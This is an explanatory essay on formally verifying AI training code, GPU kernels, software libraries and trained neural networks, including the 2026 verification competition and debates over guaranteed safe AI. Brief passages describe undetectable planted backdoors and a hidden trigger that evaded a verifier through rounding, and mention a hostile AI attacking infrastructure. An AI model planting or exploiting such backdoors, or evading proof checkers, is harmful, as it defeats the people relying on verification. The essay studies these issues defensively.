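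Suppose the simple program computes ac + bd. In the plan, one GPU computes ac, another computes bd, and a communication step adds the two and gives both GPUs the total. If a defect leaves out that step, the first GPU continues with ac alone. The solver can return a counterexample such as a = c = 0 and b = d = 1, where the right answer is 1 and the first GPU has 0. This comparison involves no rounding, so any disagreement comes from a defect in the plan or in the simple program, whereas in an ordinary test a missing sum can look like rounding error.

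A large model has too many numbers for a solver to handle at once, so TrainVerify cuts the graphs of the two versions into stages and checks each stage separately. If a stage's inputs match across the versions and the stage preserves the match, its outputs also match and become the inputs of the next stage. The tool also shrinks the arrays. Every element of a matrix product comes from the same formula applied to different inputs, and the positions of those inputs change in a straight line with the position of the element. Two straight lines that agree at 0 and at 1 agree everywhere. Lu and colleagues proved on paper that if the two versions agree at the first two positions along each dimension, they agree on arrays of any size.

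They ran the tool on one computer with 32 processor cores and 1.34 terabytes of memory.

| Model | Weights (billions) | GPUs in the plan | Hours to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 | 512 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3 | 70 | 512 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3 | 405 | 8,192 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16 | 128 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 236 | 512 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 2,048 | 9.0 |

Nine hours on one machine is very little compared with weeks of training on thousands of GPUs. Lu and colleagues also recreated 14 real bugs from Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed and nnScaler, the framework TrainVerify is built on, and TrainVerify detected each within a minute. It also found new bugs, including one in an nnScaler example where the plan could split a text into pieces without splitting the list of word positions to match, so the model treated every piece as the beginning of a text.

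Custom GPU code had discouraged TTrace's developers from attempting such proofs. TrainVerify leaves that code out and assumes that the GPU routines and communication libraries are correct. It also does not cover errors in how a program manages its memory, such as updating the stored gradients of only some weights. The DeepSpeed defect that discarded seven eighths of the training examples was similar to this kind of error. nnScaler computes the overall size of the gradient in code outside the graph, so Lu and colleagues wrote an equivalent calculation and verified that instead.

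Some plans also deliberately depart from the model, for example by routing tokens only to experts on nearby machines. The user can tell TrainVerify to substitute the exact version before checking, but the proof then covers a slightly different program from the one that runs. The simple program also serves as the specification, so if it averages the batch averages, as the faulty gradient accumulation code did, a plan that copies this error will pass.

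### Proofs about GPU routines

In autumn 2026 several groups turned to verifying GPU kernels, the routines that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on the chip. Language models write a growing share of these kernels. *LARK* (2026) sets the task of proving that a kernel computes the same result as a reference, given a model of the machine and a description of how data enter and leave its memory. A kernel's many threads run at once, so each proof must also show that the result does not depend on which thread finishes first. ByteDance's engineers lost five days to a defect caused by this kind of dependence.

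*LARK* also lists what no such proof can establish: that the model matches the hardware, that the formal version of the reference means the same as the original, and that the program calling the kernel meets the description's requirements. For instance, the description may require input and output to occupy separate regions of memory. If the program supplies overlapping regions, even a proved kernel may overwrite its input before reading it.

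*Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026) models PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia's chips. It proves simple versions of three important programs correct: a matrix multiplication, the attention method FlashAttention, and a mixture-of-experts calculation that uses three kernels in a row. Unlike the earlier tool Volta, its model can handle kernels whose execution path depends on the data. Nvidia's software still has to translate PTX into the chip's instructions, and the proofs assume that it does so correctly.

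In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026), AI agents help prove that kernels are correct. A solver first tries to show that a new kernel matches the PyTorch operation, and if the solver fails, a specialist agent continues the proof in Lean. An automatic audit rejects any proof that depends on axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, so an agent cannot simply assume a rule like x/x = 1.

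Other tools compare whole models. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) compares implementations of one model in different frameworks, where somebody might swap the rows and columns of a matrix, as happened with gpt-oss-20b. It describes three earlier tools, Aerify, Entangle and Scalify, that try to rewrite one implementation's computation graph into the other's with rules such as x(y + z) = xy + xz. Such a tool may fail to prove that two equivalent programs match because it lacks a rule it needs, so the 2026 system looks for new rules while it runs.

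TrainVerify and *LARK* use exact real numbers, so a proof of this kind would have missed the mixed-precision defect in Claude's servers, where the two operations agree over the real numbers. It would also miss the rounding differences between training and serving programs. To catch such problems, developers still need bit-for-bit comparisons or proofs about floating-point arithmetic.

### From twenty person-years to a few weeks

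For a long time the standard example of how much work a proof takes was seL4, the core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the effort as 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. Verified programs also tended to be slow, because each optimisation needs its own proof. In *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, Abdulaziz and Kurz (2021) proved correct a program that translates planning tasks into conditions for a SAT solver. Their program was about ten times slower than the unverified planner Madagascar, but using it as a reference revealed that Madagascar sometimes wrongly reports that no plan of a certain length exists.

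In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For 239 existing test programs from OSS-Fuzz, Claude proved that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on every possible input under 64 megabytes, which is more inputs than fuzzing could ever cover. The proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs.

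The guarantee applies to a single-threaded program, with all its libraries built in, running on a model of a RISC-V processor with modelled Linux behaviour and a fixed amount of memory. It does not cover code that the program loads as it runs. The proofs are about the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler. This is a real advantage because Li and colleagues found many silent defects in PyTorch's compiler. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs' total length at about 180 million lines, with some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, so some of the proofs apply to repaired versions.

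The comparison with seL4 makes the new method look somewhat stronger than it is. The seL4 team proved that their program does what its specification requires, which is much harder than proving that it doesn't crash. Most of the OSS-Fuzz test programs that Qian and colleagues inspected could detect only crashes, so a specification taken from one of them would rule out only crashes. An image library that decoded every picture upside down would satisfy it. Most of the AI defects described so far did not cause crashes, so a proof of this kind would have missed them.

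Claude also proved some stronger properties. OpenNET reports a proof that the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard, and another that a new interpreter for part of the Python language follows a formal description of standard Python's behaviour. When the developers ran 1.7 million random programs in both the new interpreter and standard Python, the results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases. The other 850 or so programs all involved known edge cases, so the formal description evidently does not match standard Python everywhere.

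### Can anyone prove a running program correct?

Computer scientists argued about the value of such proofs long before anyone could produce them in bulk. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis said that mathematicians come to trust a theorem as colleagues read its proof, teach it and use it in their own work, which exposes mistakes. They argued that proofs about programs could never earn this kind of trust because they are so long and dull that nobody would read them. They also doubted that proofs of small algorithms would ever extend to large systems full of patches and special cases, and pointed out that the step from what people want to a formal specification cannot itself be formal. Leslie Lamport replied that a theorem either follows from its axioms or does not, whatever its readers think.

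The philosopher James Fetzer thought the social process was irrelevant, since readers can accept a bad proof and ignore a good one. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), he argued that mathematics can settle how an abstract machine behaves, because people define that machine, but that we can learn how a physical computer behaves only from experience. He concluded that a proof cannot, even in principle, guarantee how a running program will perform. Ten computer scientists replied in the same journal that he had distorted the aims and practice of their field. The logician Jon Barwise observed that the same gap exists between all applied mathematics and the world.

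No one will read 180 million lines of Rocq, so the complaint that nobody reads the proofs is truer than ever, but it matters much less. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that a language model can write nonsense without doing harm, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. People still have to scrutinise the checker, but they can do so because it is one small program that thousands of projects share. The social process that De Millo and his co-authors described now applies to the checker instead of to each proof. Their doubts about scale now look mistaken, at least for limited properties such as the ones TrainVerify and Claude proved.

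Fetzer's objection still holds, and it has practical consequences. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. They proved, among other things, that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. The blogger removed the proofs and documentation so that Claude would not know the code was verified, then had Claude search for bugs. In almost 106 million runs, Claude found no memory errors in the proved code.

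Claude did find a bug in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program needs to run. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. If a file gives n as 2^64 − 1, the largest number the processor can hold, the sum wraps round to 23, and the program then tries to read an enormous amount of data into 23 bytes. Every such proof had assumed that the runtime was correct. Claude also crashed the part of lean-zip that reads archive headers, which had not been verified. The post compares this with an earlier study of the C compiler CompCert, which found bugs only in the unverified part.

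Fetzer was therefore right that the proof did not guarantee the running program. But his argument gives no reason to prefer testing, which relies just as much on the hardware behaving tomorrow as it does today. The blogger could also tell from the proofs where the remaining defects had to be. The faulty chips that corrupted ByteDance's training runs are a better example of Fetzer's point, because no proof about the code could have ruled them out.

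The objection about specifications has strengthened the most. A checker rejects an invalid proof, as Kleppmann says, but it accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the difficulty moves to choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but the evidence from Certigrad and the Python interpreter supports their argument.

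One way around the problem is to take the specification from an existing program. TrainVerify uses the single-device model as its specification. In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, which covers translations from Rocq to Lean, a tool derives from the source code the theorem that any correct translation must satisfy. This approach is limited because the original program may itself be wrong, and a new reward function or loss has no original.

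A developer can still prove that code meets one requirement without specifying everything else it should do. For example, some graders at Anthropic and OpenAI received the models' reasoning, which violated the simple rule that the reward must not depend on the chain of thought. A developer could state that rule formally and prove that the ordinary code assembling a grader's input follows it, without defining what a good answer is.

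## Whether a trained network can be verified

A proof that training code computes the right gradients holds whatever weights the training produces. People can also prove things about the finished network, which is a fixed function once training ends. They usually try to prove that every input in a given region produces an output that meets a given condition. For example, the region might contain every version of one 32-by-32-pixel photograph in which each colour value differs from the original by at most one step out of 255, and the condition might be that the network still labels the picture "cat". This property is called local robustness. The region contains more than 10^1,465 pictures, so nobody could test them all, but a proof covers every one. The proof does not establish that the photograph shows a cat, which a person has to judge.

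### Bounds for a network with two neurons

Many networks use the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with 0. Suppose a network has one input x, between −1 and 1, two neurons a and b, and an output y:

a = ReLU(x + 1)

b = ReLU(x)

y = a − b

The requirement is that y is never negative. The simplest way to check it is to carry an interval through the network. Since x + 1 lies between 0 and 2, so does a, and b lies between 0 and 1. These intervals place y between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2, which does not prove the requirement.

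These bounds are correct but loose. For y to be −1, a would have to be 0 while b was 1, but a is 0 only when x is −1, and b is 1 only when x is 1. Interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as if they could vary independently. In a deep network, each layer's bounds are calculated from the loose bounds of the layer before, so the looseness accumulates.

Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact answer. If x is at most 0, then b is 0 and y is x + 1, which lies between 0 and 1. If x is at least 0, both neurons pass on their inputs unchanged, and y is (x + 1) − x = 1. So y always lies between 0 and 1, and the requirement holds.

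Many verifiers first try a method between these two, which keeps track of what the neurons have in common. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines a zonotope as a centre plus movements along fixed directions, each controlled by a number ε between −1 and 1. Here x is ε₁ and a is 1 + ε₁. The graph of b has a bend in it, so the verifier encloses it in a sloping band, ¼ + ½ε₁ + ¼ε₂, where ε₂ covers the width of the band. Subtracting gives

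y = ¾ + ½ε₁ − ¼ε₂

| Method | Range found for y |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 to 2 |
| Zonotope | 0 to 1.5 |
| Case-splitting | 0 to 1 |

The zonotope proves the requirement without splitting because part of ε₁ cancels. It would not prove that y never exceeds 1, although that is also true. In the terms of *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), intervals and zonotopes are sound, because they never confirm a false property, but incomplete, because they fail to confirm some true ones.

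### Why exact search can take so long

Every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative doubles the number of cases. With 300 such ReLUs there are about 2 × 10^90 cases, the same as the number of possible assignments in a SAT problem with 300 variables. Verifiers therefore compute quick bounds first and split a case only when the bounds don't settle it. This is called branch and bound.

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a method that was fast for every network would also be fast for SAT and thousands of other problems for which most computer scientists think no such method exists. The proof turns a logical formula into a network. The clause "x or y", for instance, becomes

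1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

which is 0 if x and y are both 0, and 1 if either is 1. For "not y", the network uses 1 − y. The network adds up these values, and the total equals the number of clauses only if every clause is satisfied.

Inputs between 0 and 1 must also be ruled out, because the four contradictory clauses used earlier to illustrate certificates all score 1 when x and y are both ½. Another output can do this by computing x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. If a verifier could always quickly determine whether some input gives a full score while keeping this output at 0, it could quickly solve any such formula.

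The theorem concerns the hardest networks, and the networks people want to use may be easier. One standard test set is ACAS Xu, 45 small networks of 300 neurons each that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first checked these networks, some properties took days and some runs never finished. In 2026 three verifiers settled all 186 properties, with a limit of 116 seconds for each.

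### What verifiers solved in 2026

That result comes from an annual competition, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The field is growing. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks, while the previous one had 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in its main track, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, proved or refuted 3,164 of the 3,373 properties in the main track, or 94 per cent. It refutes a property by finding a counterexample, an input in the region whose output breaks the condition.

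| Networks | Weights | Properties | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Database and video-streaming functions | 33,000 to 37 million | 194 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
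| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 was by far the largest network, but some of its properties allowed changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers were tiny, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. They are also the closest in design to language models. To make them easier to verify, the team that proposed them had already reduced the number of layers and replaced one type of layer.

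BLOOM, with 176 billion weights, is about 1,300 times as large as VGG16 and more than two million times as large as either vision transformer. The 94 per cent is also not an estimate of how often a verifier would succeed on an ordinary network, because the people who proposed the benchmarks often removed properties that were too easy, and they chose time limits to fit the competition.

### When the verifier is wrong

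Verifiers have defects too. The competition recorded 1,135 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Of these, 955 came from a new tool called Agate, whose author traced its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, had 94. The winner had one, on a benchmark its own team designed to expose false proofs. The benchmark hides counterexamples where the usual searches miss them.

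The competition's organisers usually do not know the right answer. They count a reported proof as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so false proofs can go unnoticed. ACT, which finished tenth, reported proofs of all 200 vision transformer properties and received full marks, while the winner proved 123. This may be a real advance, but ACT had ten wrong results on other benchmarks. The team that proposed the vision transformer benchmark had also removed nearly all the properties with known counterexamples, so the benchmark was unlikely to expose a false proof.

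Claude Code wrote Vibecheck over two months under the direction of researchers at Stony Brook University. The verifier finished second with no recorded errors, which is good evidence that AI can write a strong verifier, but the same limit applies to Vibecheck's 1,947 reported proofs. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require a checkable certificate with each proof, as the SAT competition does.

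Some verification errors occur because a verifier assumes exact real-number arithmetic, while floating-point arithmetic rounds. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found images that a network misclassified because of rounding, although a complete verifier had declared the network robust around them. Dániel Zombori and colleagues then built a network with a hidden trigger that the verifier failed to detect because of its own rounding errors.

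A verifier can account for rounding error in its own calculations by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT, which finished third with no recorded errors, guards against this error when it runs on an ordinary processor. But the program that runs the network also rounds, and a server may add the same numbers in a different order from one request to the next. If the resulting difference switched some behaviour on or off, a proof in exact arithmetic would cover only one of the two cases.

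Researchers have tried verifying the program itself, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight general-purpose program verifiers on 912 problems. In its basic setup, ESBMC made no mistakes, but it settled only 162 problems and ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC settled 371 correctly but gave 121 false alarms, which fell to 25 when it had the code of a mathematical library. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses rounding errors in guarantees that rely on a limit to how fast a network's output can change.

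The competition has fixed a related problem in its rules, which used to accept counterexamples that broke the conditions slightly. One tool could therefore prove a property while another refuted it, and both could be right under the rules. Since 2026 a counterexample has had to lie exactly within the region. A counterexample whose output misses the condition by no more than 0.0001 still earns the tool its points, but it does not count against tools that reported a proof. The organisers acknowledge that the verdict on a borderline case can still depend on the software that runs the network.

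### Is full verification out of reach?

Many people doubt that anyone will ever fully verify a system such as a large language model. They argue that verification needs a specification, and that tasks learned from examples do not have a complete one. Even partial properties take too much computation to prove for large networks, and a proof about a network would not cover the world in which it acts.

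A proof needs a specification, but the specification can cover a single requirement. The database networks in the competition estimate, among other things, how many records a query will return. Nobody has a formula for the right estimate, but the error should stay within set limits, and for some pairs of queries one estimate should be larger than the other. The winner proved all 194 properties of this kind. Such proofs are useful, but they don't show whether the network is right in other respects.

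The lack of a complete specification is the strongest part of the argument, since developers use machine learning when they cannot write one. One way around this is to use another network as part of the specification. In one benchmark, a generator draws road scenes with a car at a chosen distance, and the verifier checks whether a second network estimates that distance correctly. The winning verifier proved 8 of the 21 properties and refuted 12. But the proofs cover only pictures that the generator can draw, and nobody has proved that these include every real road scene.

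The physicist Max Tegmark suggests replacing the network with code that can be proved correct. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, he describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method extracted the learned algorithm as Python code, and his group then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. In a later talk with the same title, he argues that people should stop assuming they will deploy powerful networks directly. This is a good approach for addition, which has an exact specification. Code extracted from a network that recognises cats would be easier to read than the network, but there would still be no specification to verify it against.

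*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run a model and look at its outputs may have to try every input. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are about 10^53 texts of ten tokens. A photograph of a cat has far more possible versions, but a verifier that uses the network's weights can check them together because they form a simple region. Language is harder partly because sentences with similar meanings do not form such a region.

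Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, construct an artificial region of inputs by enclosing the lists of numbers that represent a word and its synonyms in the smallest convex shape that contains them. The shape also contains points that correspond to no word, so a counterexample may not be a sentence anyone could write. They use the method on single layers of GPT-2 to check whether the simplified networks that researchers use to interpret a layer behave like the layer itself. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also proves bounds on the attention calculations in GPT-2's first two layers, using five sample texts for each.

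Nobody has yet combined such results into a proof about all of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Ladner and Althoff propose to verify each block separately and then show that its possible outputs lie within the inputs assumed for the next block. In one of the layers they tested, the region of inputs they could handle was five times too small for this. They also found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next token in 21 per cent of cases, so even a better verifier could not prove that the prediction stays the same in those cases.

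There are two reasons to think verification will become easier. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that formal methods still work only on small networks, but predicts that they will become feasible for individual properties of models with billions of weights. Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but these networks are less accurate. The best such network for small photographs in the 2026 competition classified 85 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly, while ordinary networks exceed 95 per cent. Verifiers could prove that it was both correct and robust for only 60 per cent, even though the permitted change was only two steps out of 255.

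A proof about a network applies to the physical world only when combined with other proofs. A set of slides from the Topos Institute (2025) distinguishes three kinds of proof. Suppose a network controls a car's brakes. An environment proof might show that the car never hits the one in front if it always brakes when the gap falls below 40 metres. An embedding proof would show that a gap of 40 metres reaches the network as the number 0.4, and a network proof would show that the network brakes for every input below 0.4. If the road is icy, the network proof still holds, but the environment proof may not.

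Such models of the environment can themselves be learned. In another benchmark, the winner settled all 80 properties about the stability of a controller for a small drone, but the benchmark used a neural network trained to approximate the drone's flight in place of the laws of motion. Mazouni and colleagues found that several methods for verifying learned policies need a formal model of the environment. ProVe, a method that does not need one, calculates what share of the possible inputs would make the policy break a rule about its behaviour, without predicting what would happen next.

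The usual reply, which comes from Barwise, is that all applied mathematics faces this gap between a model and the world. Engineers calculate that a bridge will stand if the steel and the loads are as they assume, then check those assumptions by measurement. The reply is right for brakes and drones, because engineers understand their physics well, but it is much weaker for a chatbot, because nobody has a comparable model of the people who read its answers.

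### What Rice's theorem and hidden flaws establish

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, shows that no single method can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does. Some critics think this rules out verification, but the theorem does not rule out a proof about one particular program, and people have proved many programs correct.

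Rice's theorem is even less of an obstacle to verifying a fixed network. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, and if each is a 32-bit number, there are 2^160 possible inputs, or about 10^48. A computer could in principle try them all, but this would take far too long. The practical problem is therefore computing time, which better methods can reduce. An AI agent that can write and run programs with unlimited memory is closer to the kind of program the theorem covers, but its developers could still restrict it to programs that come with proofs.

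Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can plant a flaw in a classifier that nobody can detect efficiently by testing it. For certain training methods, nobody can detect the flaw efficiently even by examining the weights. This limits what a buyer can learn about a network supplied by an untrusted source. It does not show that accidental defects are equally hard to detect, or that an honest developer cannot build a network together with a proof about its behavior.

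### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out the most ambitious plan for using verification. It calls for a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

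The plan is strongest where the verifier checks the AI's proposals rather than the AI itself. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro defended this idea in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. A possibly unsafe AI would supply a design or control action with a proof, and a small trusted program would check the proof, much as a validator checks a language model's plans.

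A power grid would be a good place to try verifying a trained network. Engineers have accepted equations for power flow and clear limits on voltage and on the load each line can carry. In one competition benchmark, networks predicted how a grid should run, and the winner settled 68 of 69 questions about how far the predictions could break those rules. According to the benchmark's proposal, the changes in demand it allowed did not exactly match physical laws, but improving that part does not require solving any deep problem.

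Andrew Dickson argued the opposite in his 2024 post, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. His main objection, like Fetzer's, is that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. NASA's engineers used a formal tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

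He also thinks that the worst dangers are too complicated to model. He argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 researchers simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. No one could collect the starting data either. A map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1,400 terabytes, so a map of the whole brain at the same detail would take up over a billion terabytes.

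Dickson's last objection is that someone who receives a proof that a machine is safe still has to establish that the machine in front of them is the one the proof covers. A person using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect it at all.

One reply on the Alignment Forum argues that Dickson attacks a stronger proposal than the one its supporters made. They had suggested, for example, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That requires a rule about which sequences the machine may produce, but not a simulation of a body. The reply is right that a cautious rule can replace a detailed model, but such a rule also forbids many harmless things and misses any danger that the people who wrote it did not know about.

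Omohundro replied that people should design systems that can be verified, and that physicists already know the laws behind everyday events. Another commenter answered that scientists still rely on experiments to connect those laws with ordinary materials. Nobody could use quantum field theory alone to predict in detail how water freezes under pressure.

The strongest objection in the discussion concerns software alone. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But to state the requirement that it never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server through a series of ordinary requests, the programmer would have to know every way in which other systems can fail. When questioned, Omohundro described a narrower aim of securing hardware, cryptography and other infrastructure against attacks by AI. His critic accepted this as a useful supplement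 but noted that a hostile AI could act outside the protected infrastructure.

Later events have supported Omohundro on one point and Dickson on another. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human with a PhD by 2026, and he was right to expect that proofs would then become easy to produce, as Claude's work on 123 software libraries shows. Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs, but he doubted that it would help as much with models and specifications, where progress has been much slower.

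Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, favours using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace other work on AI safety. He says some proposals need biological knowledge comparable to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He also thinks that developers who used only verified tools could not compete with those who built generally capable AI. Tegmark would address that problem with a law banning artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, just as countries ban the sale of drugs without them. Such a law might remove the competitive disadvantage, but regulators would still have to decide which harms the bounds should cover. Dickson's example of a harm from a chatbot is misinformation, which can be a genuine photograph shown out of context.
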